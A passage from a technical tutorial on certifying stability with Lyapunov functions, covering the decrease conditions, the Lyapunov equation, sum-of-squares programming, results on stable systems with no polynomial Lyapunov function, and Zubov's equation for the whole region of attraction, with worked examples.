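# Learning Lyapunov functions with sum-of-squares programming, Zubov's equation and neural networks

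## What a Lyapunov function proves

A Lyapunov function assigns a number to every state of a dynamical system, and that number falls as the system moves until it reaches its minimum where the system comes to rest. Such a function proves that the system settles there, so there is no need to solve the equations of motion. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced the method in his doctoral thesis of 1892. It attracted little attention until the Cold War, when engineers needed stability proofs for aerospace guidance systems that were too nonlinear for other methods. Much of the present interest comes from machine learning, because neural networks increasingly control vehicles, robots and power systems. Li, Zhong and colleagues point out in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) that good test results are not a guarantee.

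The intuition behind a Lyapunov function comes from energy. Tedrake (2024) begins with a damped pendulum in *Underactuated Robotics*, a set of MIT course notes. Friction drains the pendulum's energy at a rate proportional to the square of its angular velocity, so the energy can never rise, and the pendulum ends up hanging still. This argument doesn't require a formula for the pendulum's motion. It also works with any function that has the right properties, not just physical energy, so the method applies even to systems with no meaningful notion of energy.

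### States, policies and regions of attraction

The state of a system is the list of numbers that, together with the equations, determines its future. For the pendulum, these are the angle and the angular velocity. A policy, which control engineers call a controller, is a rule that maps the state to an action, and is often a neural network. If the dynamics are x' = f(x, u), where x' is the rate of change of the state x and u is the action, then a policy π gives the closed-loop system x' = f(x, π(x)), which has no free inputs. Lyapunov analysis deals with this closed-loop system, so from here on f(x) means f(x, π(x)). For systems that move in discrete steps, f(x) is the next state instead of the rate of change.

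An equilibrium is a state in which the closed-loop system remains if it starts there. An attractor is a state or set of states to which all nearby trajectories converge. The pendulum has one equilibrium hanging down and another balanced upright, but only the first is an attractor. An attractor's region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which trajectories converge to it. The size of this region matters in practice because a power grid that a fault has pushed away from its operating point will recover by itself only if the fault leaves it inside the region.

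The proofs rely mostly on two more kinds of set. A sublevel set of V contains the states at which V is at most some number c. A trajectory that enters a forward invariant set never leaves it. *Computation of Lyapunov functions using Zubov’s equation and meshless collocation* (Giesl and Hafstein, 2026) calls the region of attraction, as defined here, the "domain of attraction". *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2023) uses "region of attraction" for any forward invariant subset of that domain.

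### The conditions and why they work

Shift the coordinates so that the equilibrium sits at 0. A Lyapunov function V is zero there and positive at every other state of the set in question. It must also satisfy the decrease condition, which in continuous time reads

∇V(x) · f(x) < 0 for every x in the set except 0.

The left-hand side is the slope of V in the direction in which the system is moving, so by the chain rule it is the rate at which V changes along the trajectory. In discrete time the condition is simpler and needs no derivatives:

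V(f(x)) < V(x) for every x in the set except 0.

Suppose the conditions hold on all of a bounded sublevel set V ≤ c. A trajectory that starts in this set cannot leave it, because V would have to rise above c, and V decreases along trajectories. The set is therefore forward invariant. Since V keeps decreasing but cannot drop below zero, it approaches a limit. If that limit were a positive number L, the trajectory would stay in the region where L ≤ V ≤ c. This region is closed and bounded and does not contain the equilibrium, so the rate of decrease has a minimum m > 0 on it. V would then fall by at least m per unit of time and drop below L in finite time, a contradiction. The limit is therefore zero. Because V is zero only at the equilibrium, every trajectory that starts in the set converges to the equilibrium, so the whole set lies inside the region of attraction. Kaslik, Balint and Balint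 give a similar proof in *Methods for determination and approximation of the domain of attraction*.

If V meets the stronger condition that its rate of change is at most −κV for some κ > 0, it shrinks at least as fast as e^(−κt). For the proof to cover every starting state, V must also grow without bound in all directions, because otherwise a trajectory could go to infinity while V kept decreasing.

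### The linear case

For linear systems, x' = Ax with a matrix A, all of this reduces to algebra. Try V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix and ᵀ marks the transpose. The rate of change of V is then xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x. Choose any positive definite Q, meaning a symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive, and solve

AᵀP + PA = −Q

for P. This is the Lyapunov equation, a set of ordinary linear equations in the entries of P.

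Take a mass on a spring with friction, with position x, velocity y, and the equations x' = y and y' = −2x − 3y. The matrix A has rows (0, 1) and (−2, −3). Let Q be the identity, and write P with rows (p, q) and (q, r). Multiplying out gives three equations:

−4q = −1, p − 3q − 2r = 0, 2q − 6r = −1.

Hence q = 1/4, r = 1/4 and p = 5/4. The eigenvalues of P are about 1.31 and 0.19, both positive, so

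V(x, y) = (5x² + 2xy + y²)/4

is positive away from the origin, and its rate of change works out to exactly −(x² + y²). The spring comes to rest from any start. There is a second way to read this V: it is the total of x² + y² that the trajectory has still to accumulate, integrated over all future time. From position 1 with no velocity, that total is 5/4.

Two more obvious candidates fail the strict inequality. The squared distance x² + y² changes at the rate −2xy − 6y², which is positive at the state (1, −0.1), so it is not a Lyapunov function for this system. The physical energy, x² + y²/2, falls at the rate 3y², which is zero whenever the mass is momentarily at rest away from the origin. The energy can still be used to prove stability with LaSalle's theorem, because the mass cannot remain in such a state.

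The linear case is also the one where the search always gives an answer. If A is stable, meaning all its eigenvalues have negative real parts, the Lyapunov equation has a positive definite solution for every choice of Q. If the solution is not positive definite, A is not stable.

Near an equilibrium, most nonlinear systems behave like their linearization, the linear system whose matrix is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at that point. When this matrix is stable, the quadratic V obtained from it is also a Lyapunov function for the nonlinear system on some neighborhood of the equilibrium, but the linear analysis does not determine how large that neighborhood is. When an eigenvalue has real part zero, the linearization may not determine whether the equilibrium is stable. For example, x' = −x³ and x' = x³ both have the linearization x' = 0, but solutions of the first converge to 0, while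 nonzero solutions of the second move away from it.

### Two running examples

Two small systems with known regions of attraction will serve throughout. The first has a single state variable:

x' = −x + x³.

For the system x' = −x + x³, the region of attraction of the equilibrium at 0 is the open interval from −1 to 1. The linearization at 0 is x' = −x, so V = x²/2 is a simple candidate for a Lyapunov function. Along solutions of the full system, V changes at the rate −x² + x⁴, which is negative for every x strictly between −1 and 1 except 0. Each sublevel set {V ≤ c} with 0 < c < 1/2 is therefore inside the region of attraction, and together these sets fill it.

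The second example has two state variables:

x' = −x + 2x²y, y' = −y.

Its region of attraction is the unbounded set of states with xy < 1, which lies between the two branches of the hyperbola xy = 1. The system converges from (100, −100) but not from (1.1, 1.1).

Here the linearization again leads to the simplest guess, half the squared distance from the origin, V = (x² + y²)/2. Its rate of change, −x² − y² + 2x³y, is negative throughout the disc x² + y² < 1.54, except at the origin, but not throughout any larger disc centred there. So this V proves convergence only from a disc of radius about 1.24, while the true region of attraction has infinite area. At (1.1, 0.65), for instance, V rises at first because the system moves away from the origin, but the trajectory eventually converges.

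The planar system also shows why the proof needs a set that trajectories cannot leave. Take V = x²/10 + y² on the box where both coordinates lie between −1.5 and 1.5. The decrease condition holds at every state of this box except the origin, yet part of the box lies outside the region of attraction. The trajectory from (1.4, 1.4), where xy = 1.96, crosses the right-hand side of the box while V is still falling and runs off to infinity. V does prove convergence from its largest sublevel set that fits in the box, an ellipse 3 units wide and a little under 1 unit high.

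This condition is easy to omit. The survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) states the stability theorem with the entire domain of V as the region of attraction. Its notation already assumes that trajectories stay in that domain, and without that assumption the box above is a counterexample. Li and colleagues, whose software checks inequalities over boxes, state the requirement explicitly. In discrete time, the next state must also lie in the box, since a single step could otherwise leave the region where V has been checked. In continuous time, the velocity must not point outward wherever the sublevel set meets the side of the box.

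### Proposing a candidate and checking it

The task is to show that there exists a function V such that the inequalities hold for all x in some set. This requires proposing a V and then proving that it satisfies the inequalities at infinitely many states. A proposed V without such a proof is a candidate. It becomes a certificate when someone proves the inequalities on a stated set and for a stated model. The certified region is the part of the region of attraction that the certificate covers.

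Proving the inequalities is enough to validate a candidate, whether it came from physical energy, the linearization, a neural network or a lucky guess. But the proof must cover every state. Suppose someone tests the squared-distance candidate for the planar system on the slightly larger disc x² + y² ≤ 1.6. The states that violate the decrease condition there form two slivers with about 0.16 percent of the area, so five hundred states drawn at random would miss both slivers nearly half the time. Liu and colleagues likewise note that training a neural network does not guarantee that the result is a Lyapunov function. It has to be checked separately, usually with a verifier, which is software that proves an inequality over a whole set or looks for a state that violates it.

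A Lyapunov function proves convergence only for a stated model, just as it does only on a stated set. Tedrake changes the scalar example to x' = −x + αx³, where α is uncertain and lies between 3/4 and 3/2. The same V = x²/2 now proves convergence only for |x| below about 0.82. A certificate computed for α = 1 is correct for that model but would mislead an engineer whose machine has α = 1.4.

For nonlinear systems, a failed search for a Lyapunov function proves very little. The equilibrium may be unstable, but a valid V may also lie outside the family of functions searched, or the search may have found one that the checking method was too weak to confirm. The disc x² + y² ≤ 1.6 lies inside the region of attraction, since xy is at most 0.8 on it, but half the squared distance is the wrong function to prove this with. Instability has to be proved another way, for example by finding an eigenvalue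 of the linearization with a positive real part.

Searching over polynomials of higher degree does not always produce a Lyapunov function. *On the Difficulty of Deciding Asymptotic Stability of Cubic Homogeneous Vector Fields* (Ahmadi, 2011) shows that stable systems with two variables and purely cubic right-hand sides can need a polynomial V of arbitrarily high degree. One such cubic system has the certificate x⁴ + y⁴ but, for some values of its parameter, no homogeneous polynomial certificate of degree six (one whose terms all have degree six). Some stable polynomial systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree.

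Converse theorems guarantee that a stable equilibrium has a Lyapunov function. For exponentially stable systems with smooth enough equations, Jones and Peet (2021) prove in *Converse Lyapunov Functions and Converging Inner Approximations to Maximal Regions of Attraction* that some Lyapunov function has a sublevel set equal to the entire region of attraction. Finding a Lyapunov function is computationally hard in general, because even checking that a given polynomial of degree four is never negative is NP-hard. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013) notes this result, which means that no known algorithm does the check efficiently in all cases.

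The choice of method therefore depends on whether the equations are known, whether the policy is still in training, and how much of the region of attraction is wanted. With trajectory data alone, there is no f to put into the decrease condition, so any guarantee must rest on further assumptions. If the equations are known and polynomial, convex optimization can search for V and prove the inequalities in the same step. Sines, neural networks and other non-polynomial terms usually require a separate verifier. If the policy is still in training, the designer can adjust it together with V until the proof succeeds, whereas a finished policy is fixed and may have no large region to certify. Solving one Lyapunov equation is enough for a small neighborhood of the equilibrium. A large region requires a search over the shape of V, and the whole region can be found from Zubov's equation, whose solution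 marks the exact boundary.

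## Searching with sum-of-squares programming

When the dynamics f are polynomials in the state, a natural choice for V is a polynomial with unknown coefficients. Its rate of change, V̇ = ∇V · f, is then also a polynomial and depends linearly on those coefficients. Both Lyapunov conditions therefore require a polynomial with adjustable coefficients, V or −V̇, to be nonnegative. Testing this exactly is NP-hard, so sum-of-squares programming instead requires the polynomial to be a sum of squared polynomials (SOS), a stricter condition that a computer can test efficiently. Parrilo developed the idea in a doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology (2000), and Papachristodoulou and Prajna (2002) applied it in *On the Construction of Lyapunov Functions Using the Sum of Squares Decomposition*.

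### From an inequality to a matrix

Let p be a polynomial of degree 2d, and let z be the vector of all monomials of degree at most d. For two variables and d = 2 these are 1, x, y, x², xy and y². Then p is SOS exactly when

p = zᵀQz

for some symmetric matrix Q that is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. Such a Q factors as LᵀL, so zᵀQz is the squared length of the vector Lz, and each entry of Lz is a polynomial. In the other direction, if p is a sum of squared polynomials, their coefficients form the rows of L.

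Here is a small case, which will be useful again below:

p(x, y) = 1.3(x² + y²)² − 4x³y.

All its terms have degree four, so z only needs x², xy and y². Multiplying out zᵀQz and matching coefficients with p gives a matrix with rows

(1.3, −2, t), (−2, 2.6 − 2t, 0), (t, 0, 1.3).

The number t is free because x²y² arises in two ways, as x² times y² and as xy times xy. The matrix has a negative eigenvalue when t = 0, which doesn't settle whether p is SOS, but all its eigenvalues are positive when t = −0.43, so p is SOS.

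A semidefinite program is this search on a larger scale, for a positive semidefinite matrix whose entries satisfy given linear equations. The problem is convex, and solvers handle it efficiently. Unknown coefficients of V enter the same equations linearly, so the solver can find V together with the matrices that prove its properties. To make the inequalities strict, one requires V − ε|x|² and −V̇ − ε|x|² to be SOS for a small ε > 0.

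The stricter demand does exclude some good candidates. Hilbert proved in 1888 that some polynomials are never negative without being SOS, but the first explicit example, due to Motzkin, came almost 80 years later:

M(x, y) = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1.

The polynomial M = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ + 1 − 3x²y² is never negative, because the average of x⁴y², x²y⁴ and 1 is at least their geometric mean, x²y². But M is not a sum of squares. If it were, the squared polynomials would have degree at most 3, because M has degree 6, and they would contain no pure powers of x or y, because M equals 1 on both axes. That leaves only the terms 1, xy, x²y and xy². The term x²y² could then come only from squaring xy, so its coefficient could not be negative, but in M it is −3.

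This gap can make a search fail. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* constructs a planar system for which half the squared distance from the origin, together with LaSalle's theorem, proves global stability. This function's rate of decrease is a shifted copy of M, and no other quadratic works, so an SOS search over quadratics fails. A search at degree four succeeds. The paper also proves that if a system in either of two classes has a polynomial Lyapunov function, it has another, usually of higher degree, that passes both SOS tests, so raising the degree far enough makes the search succeed. The two classes are planar systems, under a mild extra condition, and homogeneous systems, whose right-hand sides contain only terms of a single degree.

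### Restricting the decrease condition to a sublevel set

Most systems converge only from part of the state space, so requiring −V̇ to be SOS everywhere asks for too much. A multiplier limits the requirement to a sublevel set V ≤ ρ. Choose an SOS polynomial s and require that

−V̇ − s(ρ − V) − ε|x|² is SOS.

Wherever V ≤ ρ, the product s(ρ − V) is at least zero, so −V̇ must be at least ε|x|². Outside this sublevel set, ρ − V is negative, so subtracting the product adds a nonnegative term and V̇ may have either sign. Other constraints work the same way, with an SOS multiplier for each inequality and a multiplier of any sign for each equation.

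For the scalar system x' = −x + x³, take V = x². Then −V̇ = 2x² − 2x⁴, and the multiplier s = 2x² gives

2x² − 2x⁴ − 2x²(ρ − x²) = 2(1 − ρ)x².

The quartic terms cancel, leaving a square for every ρ up to 1. For ρ below 1, this square is also strictly positive away from the origin, so the certified intervals again fill the whole region of attraction. At ρ = 1 the remainder must vanish because the endpoints ±1 are equilibria.

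The planar system x' = −x + 2x²y, y' = −y takes more work. With V = x² + y² and s = c(x² + y²) for a constant c, the remainder is

(2 − cρ)(x² + y²) + c(x² + y²)² − 4x³y.

The first term allows every level up to ρ = 2/c, so c should be as small as possible while the quartic part stays SOS. On the unit circle x³y is at most 3√3/16, which it reaches at an angle of 30 degrees, so c must be at least 3√3/4, about 1.30. At that value the quartic part is indeed SOS:

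(3√3/4)(x² + y²)² − 4x³y = (√3/12)(x² − 3y²)² + (2√3/3)(x² − √3xy)².

The largest level is therefore 8/(3√3), about 1.54. It gives the same disc of radius 1.24 as before, so the SOS step has not shrunk the disc.

The choice of V limits the result. No proof that uses discs centred at the origin can go beyond radius √2, where the disc touches the boundary of the true region, xy < 1.

Other choices of V recover more of that region. The equations keep their form when we multiply x by a factor and divide y by the same factor, so V = x² + ky² works for every k > 0, at levels up to 1.54√k. Each of these ellipses has the same area as the disc, about 4.84, but some are long and thin. They all lie in the region of attraction, so their union, the set of states with |xy| < 0.77, does too.

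### Optimizing V and the multiplier together

In both calculations V was fixed in advance. A search for the best V must also find s, and the condition contains the product sV. This makes the problem non-convex, meaning that the average of two solutions may not be a solution. For example, the pairs (4, 1/4) and (1/4, 4) both satisfy the constraint ab ≤ 1, but their midpoint does not.

The usual remedy is to alternate between s and V, since the search for either is convex when the other is fixed. Gulisano and Gabiccini (2025), in *Global stability of vehicle-with-driver dynamics via Sum-of-Squares programming*, use a three-step version of this scheme that starts from a V for the linearized system. They first hold V fixed and find the largest sublevel set on which it decreases. Next they fit the largest possible ellipsoid inside that set, because an ellipsoid's volume is easier to optimize than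 a general sublevel set's. Finally they hold the multipliers fixed and change V so that the ellipsoid can grow, then repeat the cycle.

Even with V fixed, the product sρ couples two unknowns, so many implementations try one value of ρ after another. Gulisano and Gabiccini avoid this search by attaching the multiplier to V̇ and proving that V is at least ρ wherever V̇ = 0 away from the origin. Because ρ then enters linearly, a single semidefinite program finds its maximum. On a standard test case, the Van der Pol oscillator run backwards in time, a V of degree six recovered nearly the whole region of attraction. They then applied the scheme to a seven-state model of a car and its driver.

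Alternation needs a starting point that already satisfies the constraints, can stop making progress far from the best solution, and is not guaranteed to converge in general. The algorithm in *On the Practical Implementation of a Sequential Quadratic Programming Algorithm* (Olucak and Cunis, 2026) updates all the unknowns at once. At each iteration, it replaces products such as sV with their linear approximations around the current guess and solves the resulting convex SOS problem with a quadratic objective. It then moves some distance towards that solution, accepting steps that sufficiently improve the objective or sufficiently reduce the constraint violation. If no acceptable step exists, a separate phase tries to restore feasibility.

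On a seven-state model of the F/A-18 fighter's flight control, this method converged in 19 iterations and 53 seconds, while alternation had not converged after 100 iterations and 277 seconds. For robot arms with 4 to 24 states, it needed on average 60 percent fewer iterations and 54 percent less time than alternation. The largest arm took about 1.6 hours instead of 10. When Olucak and Cunis started from an infeasible guess, alternation could not begin, but the new method found a feasible solution for every arm. However, they prove convergence only from a sufficiently good starting point, and the feasibility phase is not guaranteed to succeed.

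### How the problem grows

The size of Q limits the method more than the lack of convexity does. For a polynomial of degree 2d in n variables, z contains (n + d)!/(n! d!) monomials, and Q has a row and a column for each. The table lists these counts for a decrease condition of degree six (d = 3).

| States | Monomials in z | Distinct entries of Q |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 55 |
| 12 | 455 | 103,740 |
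| 30 | 5,456 | 14,886,696 |

Sum-of-squares programming can handle systems with more states when the polynomials have lower degrees. The 24-state arm was feasible partly because Olucak and Cunis had approximated its closed-loop dynamics by quadratic polynomials. Symmetry and sparsity also help, since they let a solver work with several small matrices instead of one large one.

Restricting Q further reduces the computation needed. *DSOS and SDSOS Optimization* (Ahmadi and Majumdar, 2017) proposes two such restrictions. DSOS requires Q to be diagonally dominant, meaning that each diagonal entry is at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. This turns the semidefinite program into a linear program. SDSOS requires diagonal dominance only after a rescaling of the variables, which is the same as allowing only squares of polynomials with at most two terms.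 It leads to a second-order cone program, which takes more computation than a linear program but less than a semidefinite program.

In the planar example, the first row of the Gram matrix has c on the diagonal and −2 beside it, so diagonal dominance requires c to be at least 2. This lowers the largest level from 1.54 to 1 and the radius of the certified disc from 1.24 to 1. The SDSOS restriction changes neither value, because both squares in the decomposition above happen to have just two terms. Failure under either restriction is even weaker evidence about the system than failure of an ordinary SOS search.

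### Dynamics that are not polynomial

Sines and cosines are easy to remove exactly. For a pendulum with angle θ and angular velocity ω, the states S = sin θ and C = cos θ can replace the angle. Their equations, S' = Cω and C' = −Sω, are polynomial, and a free multiplier enforces the relation S² + C² = 1. *Impact of Reduced-Order Modelling on Sum-of-Squares Region-of-Attraction Certification* (Yuan, Watson and Watson, 2026) does this for the converters that connect batteries and solar plants to a power grid. When the equations contain a fraction with a positive denominator, the paper multiplies the whole right-hand side by that denominator, which changes how fast the state moves along its path but not the path itself.

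Other functions need an approximation, and the certificate then holds for the approximate model. In *Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification on Manifolds with Applications in Spacecraft Attitude Control*, Geyer, Tuttas and colleagues (2026) fit polynomials of degree two and four to the aerodynamic forces on a small satellite, and they describe the fit as coarse. Gulisano and Gabiccini also use a fitted model, but add constraints that keep every certified trajectory inside the range where the fit is accurate. Extending such a proof to the original system requires bounding the fitting error and showing that V still decreases under the worst error within that bound. If the error doesn't shrink to zero at the equilibrium, this proves convergence only to a small neighborhood of it.

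Simplifying a model to make it small enough has the same effect. The full converter models that Yuan and colleagues study have 15 and 16 states, too many for a practical SOS search, so they certified regions of attraction for reduced versions with three to six states and compared the results with simulations of the full models. In the cases they examined, the certified regions from the more complex reduced models covered less of the full model's region of attraction, even though those models' simulated boundaries were sometimes closer to the true one.

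Neural policies combine these difficulties. A common building block is the rectified linear unit, which outputs u = max(0, w) for an input w. Polynomial constraints describe it exactly:

u ≥ 0, u − w ≥ 0, u(u − w) = 0.

But every unit adds a variable. Two states and 28 units make 30 variables, which is the last row of the table, and practical networks have hundreds or thousands of units. Smooth units such as the hyperbolic tangent also need to be approximated. If the policy has not been chosen yet, it is easier to make it a polynomial from the start. Olucak and Cunis searched for V and a polynomial policy together for a space telescope with six states and finished in 74 seconds. Alternation failed on the same problem after six iterations.

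### Rounding errors

Semidefinite solvers calculate with rounded numbers and stop once the constraints hold approximately. Olucak and Cunis, for example, accept a violation of up to one part in a million. The matrix they return therefore satisfies the coefficient equations only approximately, and an eigenvalue that should be zero may be slightly negative, so the output is, strictly speaking, still a candidate.

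Maximizing the level makes this worse, because Q tends to have an eigenvalue of exactly zero at the best level. In the planar example, at c = 3√3/4, the matrix is positive semidefinite for only one value of its free entry, t = −√3/4. Floating-point arithmetic cannot represent that number exactly, and any deviation from it produces a negative eigenvalue.

Lowering the level slightly, to ρ = 1.53, solves this problem. With the earlier values c = 1.3 and t = −0.43, every number is then an exact decimal. The determinants of the upper-left blocks of Q are 1.3, 0.498 and 0.007646, all positive, which proves that Q is positive definite. The remaining coefficient, 2 − 1.3 × 1.53 = 0.011, is also positive. Anyone can check this proof by hand, and the lower level reduces the disc's area by less than one percent. The same repair works for larger problems if Q has enough margin. One rounds its entries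 to fractions, adjusts them until the coefficients match exactly, and confirms in exact arithmetic that no eigenvalue is negative.

### Stable systems with no polynomial Lyapunov function

More computing power solves none of this if the system has no polynomial Lyapunov function to find. Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo (2011) gave a very simple example:

x' = −x + xy, y' = −y.

Every trajectory converges to the origin, and Ahmadi and El Khadir (2018), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients*, give V = log(1 + x²) + y² as a certificate. No polynomial can replace it, because trajectories can travel far from the origin before converging. For k > 1, the solution that starts at (1, k) later passes through (e^(k−1)/k, 1), which is roughly (810, 1) for k = 10. A Lyapunov function must be smaller at the later point. But a polynomial grows no faster than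 a power of k along the starting points, while it grows exponentially along the later points because a global certificate must go to infinity in every direction. For large k, the polynomial would therefore be larger at the later point.

This obstacle only appears far from the origin. The linearization is stable, so a quadratic V works nearby. Ahmadi and El Khadir found a system where polynomials fail even arbitrarily close to the equilibrium. Bacciotti and Rosier had published such an example in 2005, but it depended on an irrational coefficient, which a computer could not even store exactly. The 2018 system has two variables, degree seven and whole-number coefficients. Its motion circulates along the level curves of

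W = (x⁴ + y⁴)/(x² + y²),

with a much weaker inward drift added, and W itself is a certificate. Near the origin the circulation dominates, and it visits every point of a level curve. The lowest-degree part of a polynomial V would therefore have to be constant on each of these curves. That would make it a constant times a power of W, and an algebraic check shows that no such multiple is a polynomial. The same argument excludes every analytic V, meaning one that equals its own power series near the origin.

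Both systems mix terms of different degrees. For homogeneous systems there was more hope, and Ahmadi conjectured that every stable one has a polynomial Lyapunov function, although the required degree can be arbitrarily high. Together with the result on higher degrees above, this would have meant that an SOS search eventually succeeds for every stable homogeneous system. In July 2026 Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, disproved the conjecture with a cubic system in two variables, which they discovered using GPT-5.6-Sol Pro and whose proof they checked in the proof assistant Lean. In polar coordinates it is

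r' = r³(−1 + 5 cos 2θ), θ' = r².

The state circles the origin, moving outwards near the horizontal axis and inwards near the vertical one. Averaged over a full turn the cosine contributes nothing, and the −1 pulls the state in. The function

V = r² exp(−5 sin 2θ)

compensates for the oscillation exactly: V̇ = −2r²V, which is negative everywhere except at the origin.

To see why no polynomial works, suppose first that P is a homogeneous polynomial of degree 2N that is positive away from the origin. It has the form r^(2N) p(θ) with p positive. Set g = p'/(2Np), which measures how fast P varies with the angle, relative to its degree. For P never to increase along trajectories, the function

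w = 1 − 5 cos 2θ − g

must be at least zero at every angle. Liu and Fitzsimmons compare the second Fourier coefficients of these functions, meaning the average of each function times e^(−2iθ).

The average of g is zero, because g is the derivative of a periodic function, (log p)/(2N). Hence w has average 1, and since w is never negative, its second Fourier coefficient is at most 1 in absolute value. By a theorem of Fejér and Riesz, p is a constant times the squared absolute value of a product of at most N factors 1 − αe^(2iθ), with every |α| below 1. Taking the logarithm and differentiating shows that the second coefficient of g is −i/N times the sum of the αs, so its absolute value is less than 1. The second coefficients of w and g must add up to −5/2, the second coefficient of −5 cos 2θ, but their sum has absolute value less than 2.

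The bound on g does not depend on N, so raising the degree never helps. The exponential V avoids this limit because its g is exactly −5 cos 2θ. A polynomial with terms of mixed degrees also fails, as does any other analytic function, because its lowest-degree part would have to be a homogeneous polynomial of the kind just excluded. The example also works with other coefficients. If −1 and 5 become −a and b, with a > 0, the system stays stable and the same argument applies whenever |b| is at least 2(a + 1).

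Ahmadi and El Khadir proved that every stable homogeneous system does have a rational Lyapunov function, a ratio of two polynomials, and Liu and Fitzsimmons write one out for their system. A computer could therefore test rational functions of higher and higher degree and would eventually find a certificate for any stable homogeneous polynomial system with rational coefficients. If the system were unstable, the search would run forever. Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026) prove in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* that no algorithm can decide stability for homogeneous cubic systems once the number of variables is large enough. It follows that no computable formula bounds the degree needed, because the search could then stop at that bound and report that the system is unstable.

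A month earlier Korda (2026), in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, had proved the corresponding result for stability, the weaker property that trajectories starting near the equilibrium stay near it. This confirmed a conjecture of Vladimir Arnold, who had asked in the 1970s whether an algorithm could decide stability. Korda translates a computer program into a polynomial system that is stable exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can decide in general whether programs halt.

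### Where a polynomial is guaranteed

These negative results matter less than they seem to for many engineering problems. *Exponentially Stable Nonlinear Systems have Polynomial Lyapunov Functions on Bounded Regions* (Peet, 2007) proves that if a sufficiently smooth system is exponentially stable on a bounded region, it has a polynomial Lyapunov function V that proves this stability on the same region. Exponential stability means that the distance to the equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as a constant times e^(−κt) for some κ > 0. The proof starts from a smooth Lyapunov function, which is known to exist, and approximates it by a polynomial whose derivatives are also close, so the polynomial still satisfies the decrease condition.

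The counterexamples are consistent with this theorem. Liu and Fitzsimmons's system and Ahmadi and El Khadir's system both have zero linearization, and the first approaches the origin only about as fast as 1/√t. The 2011 example converges exponentially near the origin, so it has a polynomial V on bounded regions, though not globally. The theorem therefore applies when an engineer's closed-loop system has a stable linearization and needs a certificate only for a bounded operating range inside the region of attraction.

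A search can fail even there. Peet and Papachristodoulou (2012), in *A Converse Sum of Squares Lyapunov Result with a Degree Bound*, strengthen the theorem so that V is SOS and its degree has an explicit bound. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* points out that this does not guarantee that −V̇ is SOS, which the semidefinite program also needs. The bound also depends on how fast the trajectories converge, which is usually unknown until someone proves stability.

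## Recovering the whole region of attraction with Zubov's equation

A sum-of-squares search certifies a region but does not show how much of the region of attraction it misses. The Soviet mathematician Vladimir Zubov avoided this problem by replacing the decrease condition, an inequality that many functions satisfy, with an equation. Its solution W, the Zubov function, is below 1 exactly on the region of attraction.

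Let Ω be an open set that contains the equilibrium 0. Zubov's theorem states that Ω is the region of attraction if and only if there are continuous functions W and Ψ on Ω such that

- W(0) = 0, and W lies strictly between 0 and 1 at every other state of Ω;
- Ψ(0) = 0, Ψ is positive elsewhere, and outside any small ball around 0 both W and Ψ stay above some positive constant;
- W tends to 1 at the boundary of Ω and, if Ω is unbounded, at infinity;
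- along trajectories, Ẇ = −Ψ(x)(1 − W(x)).

One chooses Ψ and solves for W. Different choices of Ψ give different W, but the set where W is below 1 is always the same. The factor 1 − W makes the rate of change of W vanish at the boundary, which is necessary because a trajectory that starts on the boundary stays there, where W = 1. Setting W = 1 everywhere outside the region of attraction also satisfies the equation, which extends W to the whole state space.

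### Where the equation comes from

Charge the system a running cost ω(x) that is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, such as |x|², and add it up over the whole future:

V(x) = ∫₀^∞ ω(x(t)) dt, where x(t) is the trajectory that starts at x.

For a linear system with a quadratic cost, this is the quadratic function given by the Lyapunov equation, as in the spring example, where the total was 5/4.

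V is finite exactly on the region of attraction. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* under two assumptions: the integrand stays above a positive constant away from the equilibrium, and the integral defining V converges for all starting states close to the equilibrium. A trajectory that starts inside the region reaches such a close state in finite time, so the integral up to that point is finite, and the rest is finite by the second assumption. A trajectory that starts outside the region never enters it. Since the region contains a ball around the equilibrium, the integrand stays above a positive constant along that trajectory forever, and V is infinite. As the starting state approaches the region's boundary from inside, the time needed to reach the ball grows without limit, so V tends to infinity.

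Over a short time dt, the remaining total drops by ω(x)dt. Hence V̇ = −ω(x), and V is a Lyapunov function on the entire region. *Maximal lyapunov functions and domains of attraction for autonomous nonlinear systems* (Vannelli and Vidyasagar, 1985) introduced the name "maximal Lyapunov function" for such a V.

An infinite value is awkward to compute with, so the last step squashes V into the range from 0 to 1. Take W = 1 − e^(−αV) for some α > 0, with W = 1 where V is infinite. By the chain rule,

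Ẇ = αe^(−αV) V̇ = −αω(x)(1 − W),

which is Zubov's equation with Ψ = αω. Other increasing functions work as well. The choice W = tanh(αV) leads to Ψ = α(1 + W)ω.

Conversely, the equation determines W once Ψ is fixed. Along a trajectory, 1 − W grows at the relative rate Ψ, and it tends to 1 if the trajectory converges to the equilibrium. So 1 − W(x) must equal exp(−∫Ψ dt), with the integral taken along the trajectory from x.

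The cost must be chosen carefully. For x' = −x³ every trajectory converges, but so slowly that the cost x² adds up to infinity from every state except 0. The cost x⁴, which is flatter near 0, works and gives V = x²/2. The opposite problem arises when a trajectory escapes to infinity so fast that it accumulates little cost. Under x' = −x + x⁵ the state goes from 2 to infinity in finite time, and the total cost with x² is only about 0.13. One remedy is to define V as infinite whenever the solution ceases to exist. Another is to multiply the right-hand side of the equation by √(1 + |f(x)|²), as in the classical form given by Camilli, Grüne and Wirth (2005) in *Calculating the domain of attraction*. The cost is then at least proportional to the distance travelled, so an escaping trajectory always has infinite total cost.

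### The two running examples

For x' = −x + x³ and the cost x², the relation V̇ = −ω becomes V'(x)(−x + x³) = −x². Therefore V'(x) = x/(1 − x²), and

V = −½ ln(1 − x²), W = 1 − (1 − x²)^(α/2).

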